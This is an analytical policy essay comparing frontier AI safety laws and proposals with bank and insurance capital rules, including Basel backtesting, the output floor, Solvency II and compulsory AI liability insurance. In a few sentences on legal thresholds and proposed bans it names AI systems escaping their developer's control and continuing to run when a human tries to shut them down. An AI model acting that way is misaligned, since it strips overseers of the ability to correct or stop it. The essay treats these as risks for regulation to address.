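Running 30,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten days and 10²⁶ in a little over three months. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the rules for systemic risk, though its provider can argue that it is an exception. The provider can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets the testing and reporting duties.

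In California, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those that pass the revenue threshold are "large frontier developers". They must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

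Revenue shows whether a company can afford these duties, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train the most capable model in the world and be subject to only the basic duties.

The harm threshold defines the "catastrophic risk" that the safety framework has to address. Besides meeting the figures in the table, an incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage but fall below the threshold, because no single fraud would come close to it.

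The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's three figures but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year start in 2028.

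New York's RAISE Act, signed in late 2025 according to the Daily Herald, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it does not require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and says they are in effect a national standard, because developers operate their models across the country.

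### Who is regulated and how much risk is allowed

These laws mostly use thresholds to decide who has duties and which dangers those duties cover, and they do not set a maximum risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and to comply with its own framework. The state decides who must have a framework, but the developer largely chooses the limits in it and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law is therefore closer to a self-declared ceiling than to a public limit on how much risk is allowed, though developers do not have to back it with capital.

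Anthropic's draft bill, AEGIS, would use similar harm figures to decide whether a model may stay in use. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of October 16, 2026, describes the procedure. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, but the payment could not depend on their findings. They would have to report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of finding it. The department, and no other part of the government, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

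The dangers reported as triggers for a suspension are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. They do not include AI-accelerated AI development, which Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 had also named as a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026).

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion sets the size of the harm, but a judge would still have to decide how likely the harm must be. A cyberattack that would cause more than $1 billion in damage is over the threshold whether its chance of happening is one in ten or one in a million. "Imminent" may also be too narrow a test for published weights, which someone could use to cause harm a year later, when a court order would no longer help.

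The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The company's framework had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures the framework proposed. Whether the draft meets that condition depends largely on how freely courts would grant suspensions.

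Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would base the limits on capabilities. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of systems that meet criteria such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut them down. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

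### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, senators negotiated over a standard that contained no figure. Developers would have owed a "duty of care", according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. The commerce secretary could have asked them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". A duty like this can cover dangers legislators have not thought of, but a developer may learn where the limit lies only when an official or a judge objects.

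By September 29 the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the election. Democrats won both houses in November. Cruz has since said he hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

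In early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state rules, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The duty of care therefore remains a proposal. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might not sign it into law.

### Compute as a measure of danger

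The most common objection to current thresholds is that training compute is a poor guide to harm. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they know of no research finding that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defended the figure as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

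OpenAI's next major model, o1, did not fit that expectation. Its ability came partly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and partly from extra computation each time it answered a user. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A training threshold also does not account for the number of models working together. Hundreds of small models running in parallel might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

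Counting the operations can be difficult too. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention the compute used to generate training data with another model. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations on its main training run, 1 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ on generating data. The law covers the model if data generation counts, which brings the total to 10.5 × 10²⁵, but not if it is excluded and the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits that do little for safety.

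An ageing threshold misses models that better training methods have made dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, it also catches more companies whose models are no longer at the frontier. A revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties but does not help with the models that the threshold misses.

These faults matter less when compute only determines who has to publish a safety framework. A mistake then burdens a harmless developer with paperwork, or leaves a dangerous one with lighter duties until someone corrects the law. If compute determined which models a company could release, the same mistakes would mean banning a harmless model or permitting a dangerous one.

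Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a fixed threshold but apply it to companies rather than to individual models. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would include a well-funded start-up with no revenue, and a company could not avoid it by training several smaller models. Anthropic's June framework combines model and company thresholds. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

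A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would be closer to what the public cares about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Independent evaluators reduce this problem if they can run their own tests.

### Thresholds that officials can update

Much of the ageing problem would disappear if somebody could revise the figures quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, but only the legislature can enact them. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, unveiled in 2025, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The EU's act gives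 officials more power, letting the European Commission amend the compute threshold on its own unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Thomas proposes an industry body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Every large developer would have to join. Minor rule changes, such as a new testing benchmark, could take effect at once, though a government agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need the agency's approval and take months.

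Revising limits quickly has drawbacks, however. Khan points out that binding rules normally require public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation for each change, and that a body with wide discretion is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. In AI, that is usually the developer. An agency that revised its thresholds every few months would have to rely heavily on the companies whose judgement the public limit was meant to replace.

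Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as regulators gain expertise. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at prescribing them in detail. If so, officials could sensibly review a developer's safety case before they could write a good general threshold.

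### Licensing before release

Under licensing, a regulator would review a model before its release and could withhold the licence if the evidence about its safety was unclear. Under pre-commitment, a developer in the same position could release the model and pay later if it caused harm. Licensing therefore makes the developer wait when safety is uncertain, whereas pre-commitment can leave the public exposed to the risk.

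The licence that Common Dreams proposes would require independent evaluation before deployment, and the government could pause training or deployment regardless of the developer's contracts. Executives who overrode safety findings would be personally liable, and neither the company nor its insurers could cover that liability. The article cites nuclear power, which Congress opened to private industry in 1954 only under federal licence, and argues that licensing made the drug and aviation industries safer without destroying them.

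Other proposals go part of the way toward limits set by public authority. Hawley and Blumenthal would require federal testing before release and make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Khan compares the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart in June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's would require an evaluation, but the evaluator could not stop the release. The developer could also go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Illinois's disclosure statement slightly resembles a licence, but developers can file it without the state finding the model safe.

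Licensing also has difficulties. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself, so a regulator might have to refuse licences without a clear test or grant them without good evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the comparison with drugs. A medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas an AI system's safety depends on how its developer monitors and protects it daily. Some dangers arise during training or internal use, before anyone applies to release the model. Licensing the company, with conditions that last as long as it operates, would deal with these points better than approving each model once.

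Someone would still have to estimate the worst case under a licensing system. Common Dreams proposes that licensed developers have insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". Setting the size of those funds requires estimating how large the harms could be, and the developer holds much of the information needed.

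## The case for the firm's own estimate above a regulatory minimum

As a compromise, bank and insurance regulators let each firm estimate its own risk but limit how much it can gain from a low estimate. The regulator prescribes the method, may multiply the result, and sets a floor on the capital requirement. The firm must hold this capital before anything goes wrong, so protection depends less on collecting a fine from a company that has just suffered a disaster.

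### The 1996 rule for trading losses

Many banks disliked the fixed charges proposed in 1993. As the Basel Committee noted in 1995, they argued that their own models were far more accurate and that measuring the same risk in two ways would be expensive. The Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) allowed them to use those models to calculate their capital requirement from the end of 1997.

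Each day, the bank estimates its ten-day VaR at 99 percent confidence. It averages these estimates over the previous 60 trading days and multiplies the average by at least three. According to *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the OCC, which regulates American national banks, the capital requirement is the larger of this product and the previous day's VaR. The bank then adds a charge for specific risk, the risk that a single issuer's shares or bonds will fall for reasons particular to that issuer.

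Suppose a bank's ten-day VaR averaged $40 million over the past 60 days and was $55 million yesterday. Three times the average is $120 million, so the bank holds $120 million plus the charge for specific risk. If its traders had taken huge positions and yesterday's VaR had jumped to $130 million, the $120 million would rise to $130 million immediately.

The multiplier was the most controversial part of the rule. Critics thought a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should have a multiplier of one. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, answer that capital equal to even a perfect VaR estimate would be too small. Losses would exceed it about once every four years, and banks with similar strategies might all run out of capital in the same week. A model fitted only to a calm year of prices may also miss the possibility of a crash.

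Regulators could have asked for a much more extreme estimate, such as the loss a bank has a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding. Hendricks and Hirtle reject this because such losses are so rare that nobody could check the figure. Multiplying a more ordinary estimate by three is crude, but it avoids false precision. Some banks did something similar for their own purposes, multiplying a ten-day figure by about five to get an annual one.

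Parkinson called the choice of three arbitrary. He thought it was probably too high for most portfolios but might be too low for investments that are hard to sell in a crisis, such as emerging-market currencies. A bank would therefore have a reason to move into assets whose risk the rule understated.

The Basel Committee kept the multiplier after testing the rule on the portfolios of several major banks. The models generally produced a lower charge than the standard method, and the Committee (1996) welcomed this as a reward for building good models. The Chicago Fed had feared that a bank would keep one model for its managers and another for its supervisor. Regulators tried to prevent this by requiring the bank to use its estimates in everyday risk management, for instance to set its traders' limits, and to put a unit independent of the traders in control of the estimates.

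### How the backtest works

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) explains how supervisors check the estimates. The bank compares each day's one-day VaR with the next day's profit or loss, and counts an exception whenever a loss exceeds the VaR. Every quarter, it adds up the exceptions over the last 250 trading days. The test uses one-day figures because a year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to tell a good model from a bad one.

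An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. The Committee divided the possible results into green, yellow and red zones, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if VaR covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
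| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If results follow a bell curve, a bank whose VaR covers 97 percent of days would have to raise it by nearly a quarter to cover 99 percent. Without that increase, it still has a 13 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Almost 11 percent of banks with accurate models would land in the yellow or red zone through bad luck.

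The Committee therefore left supervisors some discretion in the yellow zone, but the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The supervisor also investigates the model and can forbid the bank to use it if it has serious faults.

The bank in the example would have to hold $140 million instead of $120 million if it had six exceptions, and $160 million if it had ten. Suppose its true average VaR is $60 million but it has been reporting $40 million. If its results follow a bell curve, it can expect about 15 exceptions a year, which is well into the red zone. Its requirement would then rise to $160 million, but an honest bank with the same risks would already have been holding $180 million.

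The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model back up to roughly the intended coverage, so they correct an understatement more than they punish it. A bank that reports three-quarters of its true VaR and ends up with a multiplier of four holds only what it should have held from the start, and it has saved money until then. The higher multiplier alone gives a dishonest bank little reason to change, so deterrence depends largely on whether supervisors are willing to reject its model.

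### Parkinson's proposal

Parkinson suggested combining the 1996 rule with pre-commitment. A bank could choose to hold less than three times its VaR for its trading business, as long as it stayed above a floor. If its loss over a quarter exceeded the amount it had chosen, it would return to the ordinary rule for an extended period, presumably with a multiplier above three. The idea of using the ordinary rule as the penalty came from Daripa and Varotto.

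He did not specify the floor, except that it might be a multiple of VaR well below three. For illustration, take a floor of 1.5 times VaR, a cost of capital of 2 percent a quarter, and a penalty of two years with a multiplier of four. The bank with an average VaR of $40 million could then commit anything from $60 million upwards. If its daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, these are its approximate costs for the quarter:

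| Commitment | Cost of capital | Chance of a breach | Expected cost of losing the freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million (the floor) | $1.2 million | 8% | $1.3 million | $2.5 million |
| $85 million | $1.7 million | 2.5% | $0.3 million | $2.0 million |
| $120 million (the ordinary rule) | $2.4 million | No penalty applies | None | $2.4 million |

The bank does best by committing about $85 million, a little over twice its VaR. It would commit less if it could cut its losses faster, and more if its positions were hard to sell. The commitment would also cover operational and legal risks, which a VaR for market prices leaves out.

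One attraction of the proposal is that a bank that breaches its limit loses future savings instead of paying an immediate fine. But it still has to find more capital just after a large loss, which may be difficult. The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks that organised the pilot, opposed even this penalty and thought public disclosure of the breach would be enough.

The penalty is also the same however large the breach. A bank that has committed $85 million loses the same freedom whether its loss is $86 million or $400 million, so the penalty gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger loss. And if the floor is a multiple of the bank's VaR, a bank that underestimates its VaR also lowers its floor. A floor protects better against a faulty model when the regulator calculates it without using the bank's VaR.

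### The output floor

Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, includes a floor of this kind. A bank weights each asset by its risk, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and holds capital in proportion to that total. *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites several Basel Committee studies which found that these totals differed between banks by more than their portfolios could explain. The output floor prevents a bank's total from falling below 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard method would give.

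For example, a bank's models might produce $60 billion of risk-weighted assets where the standard method produces $100 billion. The floor raises the bank's total to $72.5 billion. If the bank has to hold 10 percent of that in capital, its requirement rises from $6 billion to $7.25 billion. If its models produced $80 billion, the floor would make no difference. The bank can still benefit from a better model, but its total can't fall more than 27.5 percent below the standard figure.

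The European Union has applied most of Basel III since January 1, 2025, but according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*, the output floor will not apply in full until 2032. The EU may weaken it before then. Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) finds that, of the options, making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. ECO's *Bruxelas prepara “pacote legislativo abrangente” para reforçar banca europeia* (2026) reports that the European Commission plans to propose a package of banking laws in the first quarter of 2027 and wants international standards to fit the European economy better.

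Britain published its final rules in January 2026. It will phase in the floor from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. In Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), a regulator explained that banks can keep their existing market risk models until 2028 so that Britain can align its rules with the American ones.

The American rules are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee on December 1 that she expected regulators to finish them before the end of the year (Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026)). Their March proposal would cut the capital requirements of the large Wall Street banks by about 5 percent. A 2023 draft would have raised them by as much as 20 percent, but the banks lobbied hard against it. CEPS notes that the March proposal would remove most of the banks' own models for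 credit risk. If so, an output floor would matter much less in the United States.

One of the remaining disputes is over credit lines that banks can cancel at any time. The proposal would make banks hold capital against 10 percent of the unused part of these lines. Banks object that they could cancel the lines, and regulators answer that in a crisis they might not. A developer that can switch off its model could similarly claim to need a smaller reserve, and a regulator could ask whether it would cut off its paying customers in time.

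### Insurers' own estimates

Solvency II, the European Union's directive on insurance supervision, sets a stricter standard than the 1996 bank rule and measures risk over a longer period. Under Article 101, an insurer's solvency capital requirement equals the VaR of its own funds, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, at 99.5 percent over one year. An insurer that holds exactly this amount should lose all of it only once in 200 years. Insurers can calculate the requirement with a standard formula or, if the supervisor approves, with their own model. As in banking, an insurer with its own model has to show that it also uses the model to run its business.

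Article 129 adds a lower minimum capital requirement, based on an 85 percent confidence level. This minimum must be between 25 and 45 percent of the main requirement and cannot fall below a fixed sum in euros. For an insurer with a main requirement of €400 million, the minimum would be between €100 million and €180 million. An insurer that holds less than its main requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan, and normally six months to carry it out. An insurer that holds less than the minimum has one month to submit a plan and three months to restore its capital, or it loses its licence.

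Since the minimum is tied to the main requirement, an insurer whose model is too optimistic may get a lower figure for both. Solvency II has no output floor to prevent this. Supervisors can ask an insurer with its own model to calculate the standard formula as well. Article 37 also lets them impose a capital add-on if the insurer's risks differ significantly from those assumed in its calculation, or if its management is poor. The directive treats add-ons as exceptional and requires supervisors to review them at least once a year.

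Every insurer must also carry out an own risk and solvency assessment. Under Article 45, it estimates how much capital it needs given its particular risks and plans, explains how far those risks depart from the assumptions behind its official requirement, and reports the results to the supervisor. This is quite close to a declared ceiling. But the directive forbids using the assessment to calculate a capital requirement, so a high estimate does not automatically raise the amount the insurer must hold. That should make it easier for insurers to be frank, though admitting to unusual risks may still give the supervisor grounds for a capital add-on.

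American insurance regulators rely less on the firm's estimate. Their association, the NAIC, has a model law, the *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Model Act*, which applies a common formula to figures in the insurer's accounts. The result is an amount called the authorized control level, and the regulator's powers grow as the insurer's capital falls towards it and then below it:

| Capital as a share of the authorized control level | Action level | What happens |
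|---|---|---|
| 150% to 200% | Company action | The insurer submits a plan to fix the problem |
| 100% to 150% | Regulatory action | The regulator examines the insurer and orders corrections |
| 70% to 100% | Authorized control | The regulator may take over the insurer |
| Below 70% | Mandatory control | The regulator must take over the insurer |

These steps partly avoid the problem of the bank that ignores a penalty because it will be insolvent when the penalty is due. The regulator can intervene while the insurer still has capital left, long before its policyholders go unpaid. The steps work best when losses build up gradually, because a single catastrophe could take an insurer from above 200 percent to below 70 percent in a day.

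### What a floor would do for AI

Applied to AI, the compromise might require a developer to estimate the damage it has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in a year and to set aside three times that amount. A developer that declared $2 billion would set aside $6 billion. If the regulatory minimum were $4 billion, a developer that declared $500 million would have to set aside $4 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

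The floor would matter most for rare disasters. For the developer with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage, VaR at 99.5 percent is zero. Three times VaR is therefore also zero, and only the floor would make the developer set anything aside.

Bank regulators could calculate the output floor because they already had a standard method. AI has no such method, so legislators would have to choose a figure, perhaps the $1 billion of damage in the California and Illinois laws. A single figure for all developers would have the same problems as fixed limits, although a developer that thought its risks were higher would still have to hold more. Backtesting would be even harder, because a developer has no daily profit and loss to compare with its estimates of serious harm.

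### The EU's criteria for acceptable risk

The EU's Code of Practice, which according to Mehta puts the AI Act's systemic-risk duties into practice, contains part of this compromise. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If a risk does not meet these criteria, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

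For cyberattacks, one tier might be a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and the next might be a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. A developer could accept the first with monitoring and rule out the second.

The Code requires every signatory to assess, at a minimum, the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But each signatory decides how much of each risk is acceptable. The Basel Committee, by contrast, fixed the probability and the period, and the banks only estimated the loss. Two developers could both comply with the Code and still accept very different chances of the same attack.

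The developer sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators too, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already known to be safe. The AI Office can question the criteria if they seem too lax.

Signatories do not have to commit any money against the risks they accept. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. But the fine is for breaking the law's requirements, so a developer that assessed its model properly and was unlucky might pay nothing, however much damage the model did.

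### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal is closer to Basel III in form, though its buffers are precautions instead of money. It applies to models that developers use internally for research and production, often before the public has access to them. The developer would report three figures for each model.

The first is effective compute-at-risk, a rough measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by a score for its autonomy and another for its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

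Mehta gives the example of an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying this by its autonomy score of 0.70 and its reach of 0.15 gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, its autonomy score might be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper figures and gets about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. Like a bank in the yellow zone, the developer faces a stricter requirement unless it resolves the uncertainty.

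The second figure is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. The agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but the developer's own staff did 1,200 of these, which count as only 360. Adding the weighted hours from outside contractors and a government institute brings the total to 588, below the floor of 1,000. The third figure, a robustness score from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75.

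Given these results, the developer would have to stop the agent from changing production code until an independent audit was done, and could not give it more users or tools. These restrictions would delay the developer's work and might reduce its revenue, so it would have a reason to test and disclose more.

Mehta proposes that a government coordinator collect the reports and that auditors check the scores. Regulators would also publish standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which would work like the output floor. Mehta suggests two agencies within the US Commerce Department as possible coordinators, but neither can require such reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

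All the thresholds are illustrative, and some of the arithmetic could have strange effects. Because autonomy is measured relative to the industry's most autonomous system, a rival's release could lower a model's score without making the model safer. If the leading system became twice as autonomous on this scale, the agent's compute-at-risk would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the agent would leave the strictest tier. The developer could also reach the testing floor by having its own staff do about 1,400 more hours of testing, unless the regulator discounted repetitive tests, as Mehta recommends.

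More fundamentally, unlike in banking, nobody would compare the scores with the harm that followed. Mehta proposes adjusting the buffers based on how teams respond to simulated incidents. These exercises could show whether the response works, but not whether a model with a robustness score of 0.75 is safe enough. Mehta acknowledges that the ratios and tiers might create false assurance.

### Self-regulation under government supervision

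Thomas's April 2026 proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA has attracted some powerful support. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for a regulator of this kind that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

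The body would cover any company with a model trained on 10²⁶ or more operations, and the supervising agency could change the threshold. Developers would have to submit every model, including those used only internally, to a set of safety tests, but they would not declare how much harm a model could do. They would contribute their knowledge by lending experts to help technical staff draft the rules.

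Developers might write weak rules for themselves. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats on the board and have the developers jointly elect the rest. He recognises that the board would still be tempted to write only the minimum the law demands, so the supervising agency could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This power resembles a regulatory minimum, except that it applies to the rules instead of a sum of money.

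Thomas's design has also become slower since April, when he suggested that minor changes could take effect immediately. He now thinks the agency must approve every new rule, because American law does not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. The agency might also need the power to edit the rules, and a politically motivated agency could use that power to take over the drafting.

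The body's own examiners, separate from the staff who designed the tests, would check compliance, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Thomas expects developers to support strict examination of their rivals, since each rule costs some companies more than others. That is plausible for rules that hurt one company in particular, but all the developers might prefer lax enforcement of a rule that is expensive for everyone. The agency could enforce the rules directly and penalise the body for neglecting its duties.

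A charge on companies that provide computing power would pay for all this, including salaries of around $1 million for engineers. None of the money would go into a reserve for victims, and Thomas does not propose a reserve requirement. A body like FINRA for AI could enforce such a requirement if the law created one, since FINRA's members already have to hold a minimum amount of capital under an SEC rule.

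## The case for a price set by insurers and investors

An insurer loses money when a developer's risk estimate is too low, but a regulator doesn't. Suppose a developer claims a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that believes the claim might sell it $1 billion of cover for $2 million a year. If the true chance is 1 percent, the insurer will pay out $10 million a year on average and lose $8 million, so it has good reason to check the claim before setting a price. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers suit the job because their profits depend on pricing risk accurately. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Trout works for it, so all three would gain if the idea were widely adopted.

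A developer must also pay the premium before any harm occurs, while it is still solvent, so even a developer willing to risk bankruptcy, like the bank that bets all its deposits, could not ignore it.

A premium is not a ceiling, however. The insurer promises to pay up to a limit, and someone still has to choose the limit. The main proposals divide the work in different ways:

| Design | Who sets the amount of cover | Who sets the price | Who loses if the price is too low |
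|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | The legislature | Insurers | The insurers' owners |
| Industry mutual | The legislature or the members | The mutual's own staff | The other developers |
| Catastrophe bond | The developer or a regulator | Investors, with a surcharge based on a safety index | The bondholders |
| Government indemnity | The government | A survey of experts and developers | Taxpayers |

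### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance also creates moral hazard, and in his 2025 article Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. He first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, since an insurer can only improve on inadequate care. He then asks whether the insurer would have the means and the motive to improve it.

On the first step, Trout finds the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that hurt people who are not the developer's customers. A chatbot that gives customers bad advice loses business, so its developer would want to fix it anyway. But a hospital that never bought the model has no business to withdraw if the model is used in a cyberattack against it. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share, that much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its rivals, and that founders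 of young companies tend to be overconfident.

The second step depends on what the insurer does. It can charge riskier developers more, make them pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse cover until they adopt a safeguard. Critics of this kind of private regulation point to insurers that did none of this well. Some charged too little to win customers, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information that might help someone sue them.

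Trout expects better results from an insurer that specialises in one industry and has little competition. If several insurers compete, one may pay for research that makes a customer safer, then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. But where courts judge a developer's care by the standards of its industry, a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep those standards low, because higher ones would make more of its customers liable. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes however careful it was.

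### Compulsory insurance and a ban on captives

Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many companies that build or use AI to buy about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for this business, and some would set low prices to gain customers and data. Insurers would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

He prefers a law that applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. These developers would need insurance cover of about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, which should make it harder for developers to press it into charging too little.

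Nobody currently sells cover on those terms. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit, or at most $1.5 million for the same amount.

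Insurers charge extra for dangers they do not understand, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of a premium reflects their estimate of the risk. If a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit covered only expected losses, it would mean that insurers expected to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years, but they may think the risk is lower than that.

At these prices, a large developer might use a captive insurer, which is owned by the firm it insures. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already have them. Trout would not let a captive owned by a single developer satisfy the law, because the captive would have no reason to challenge its parent's view of the risk. If it charged too little, the loss would fall on the same shareholders who had saved on the premium. If the law accepted such captives, the biggest developers would also leave the common pool, and smaller ones might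 then be unable to find cover.

A captive insurer that held $2 billion could still compensate victims. It would work like a bank-style reserve, with the developer alone judging whether it was large enough. The case for banning captives rests on the value of an outside opinion of the risk, and is weaker if the price outsiders charge mostly reflects how little they know about that risk.

### An industry mutual

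Trout would fill the gap in supply by encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Scholars on both sides of the debate accept that mutuals tend to be better than other insurers at preventing losses.

If five developers held equal shares in a mutual that provided $2 billion of cover, and one of them caused $2 billion of damage, the other four would pay $1.6 billion of it. The developers would therefore want to inspect each other's work beforehand, and unlike an ordinary insurer, they employ people who understand it. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done.

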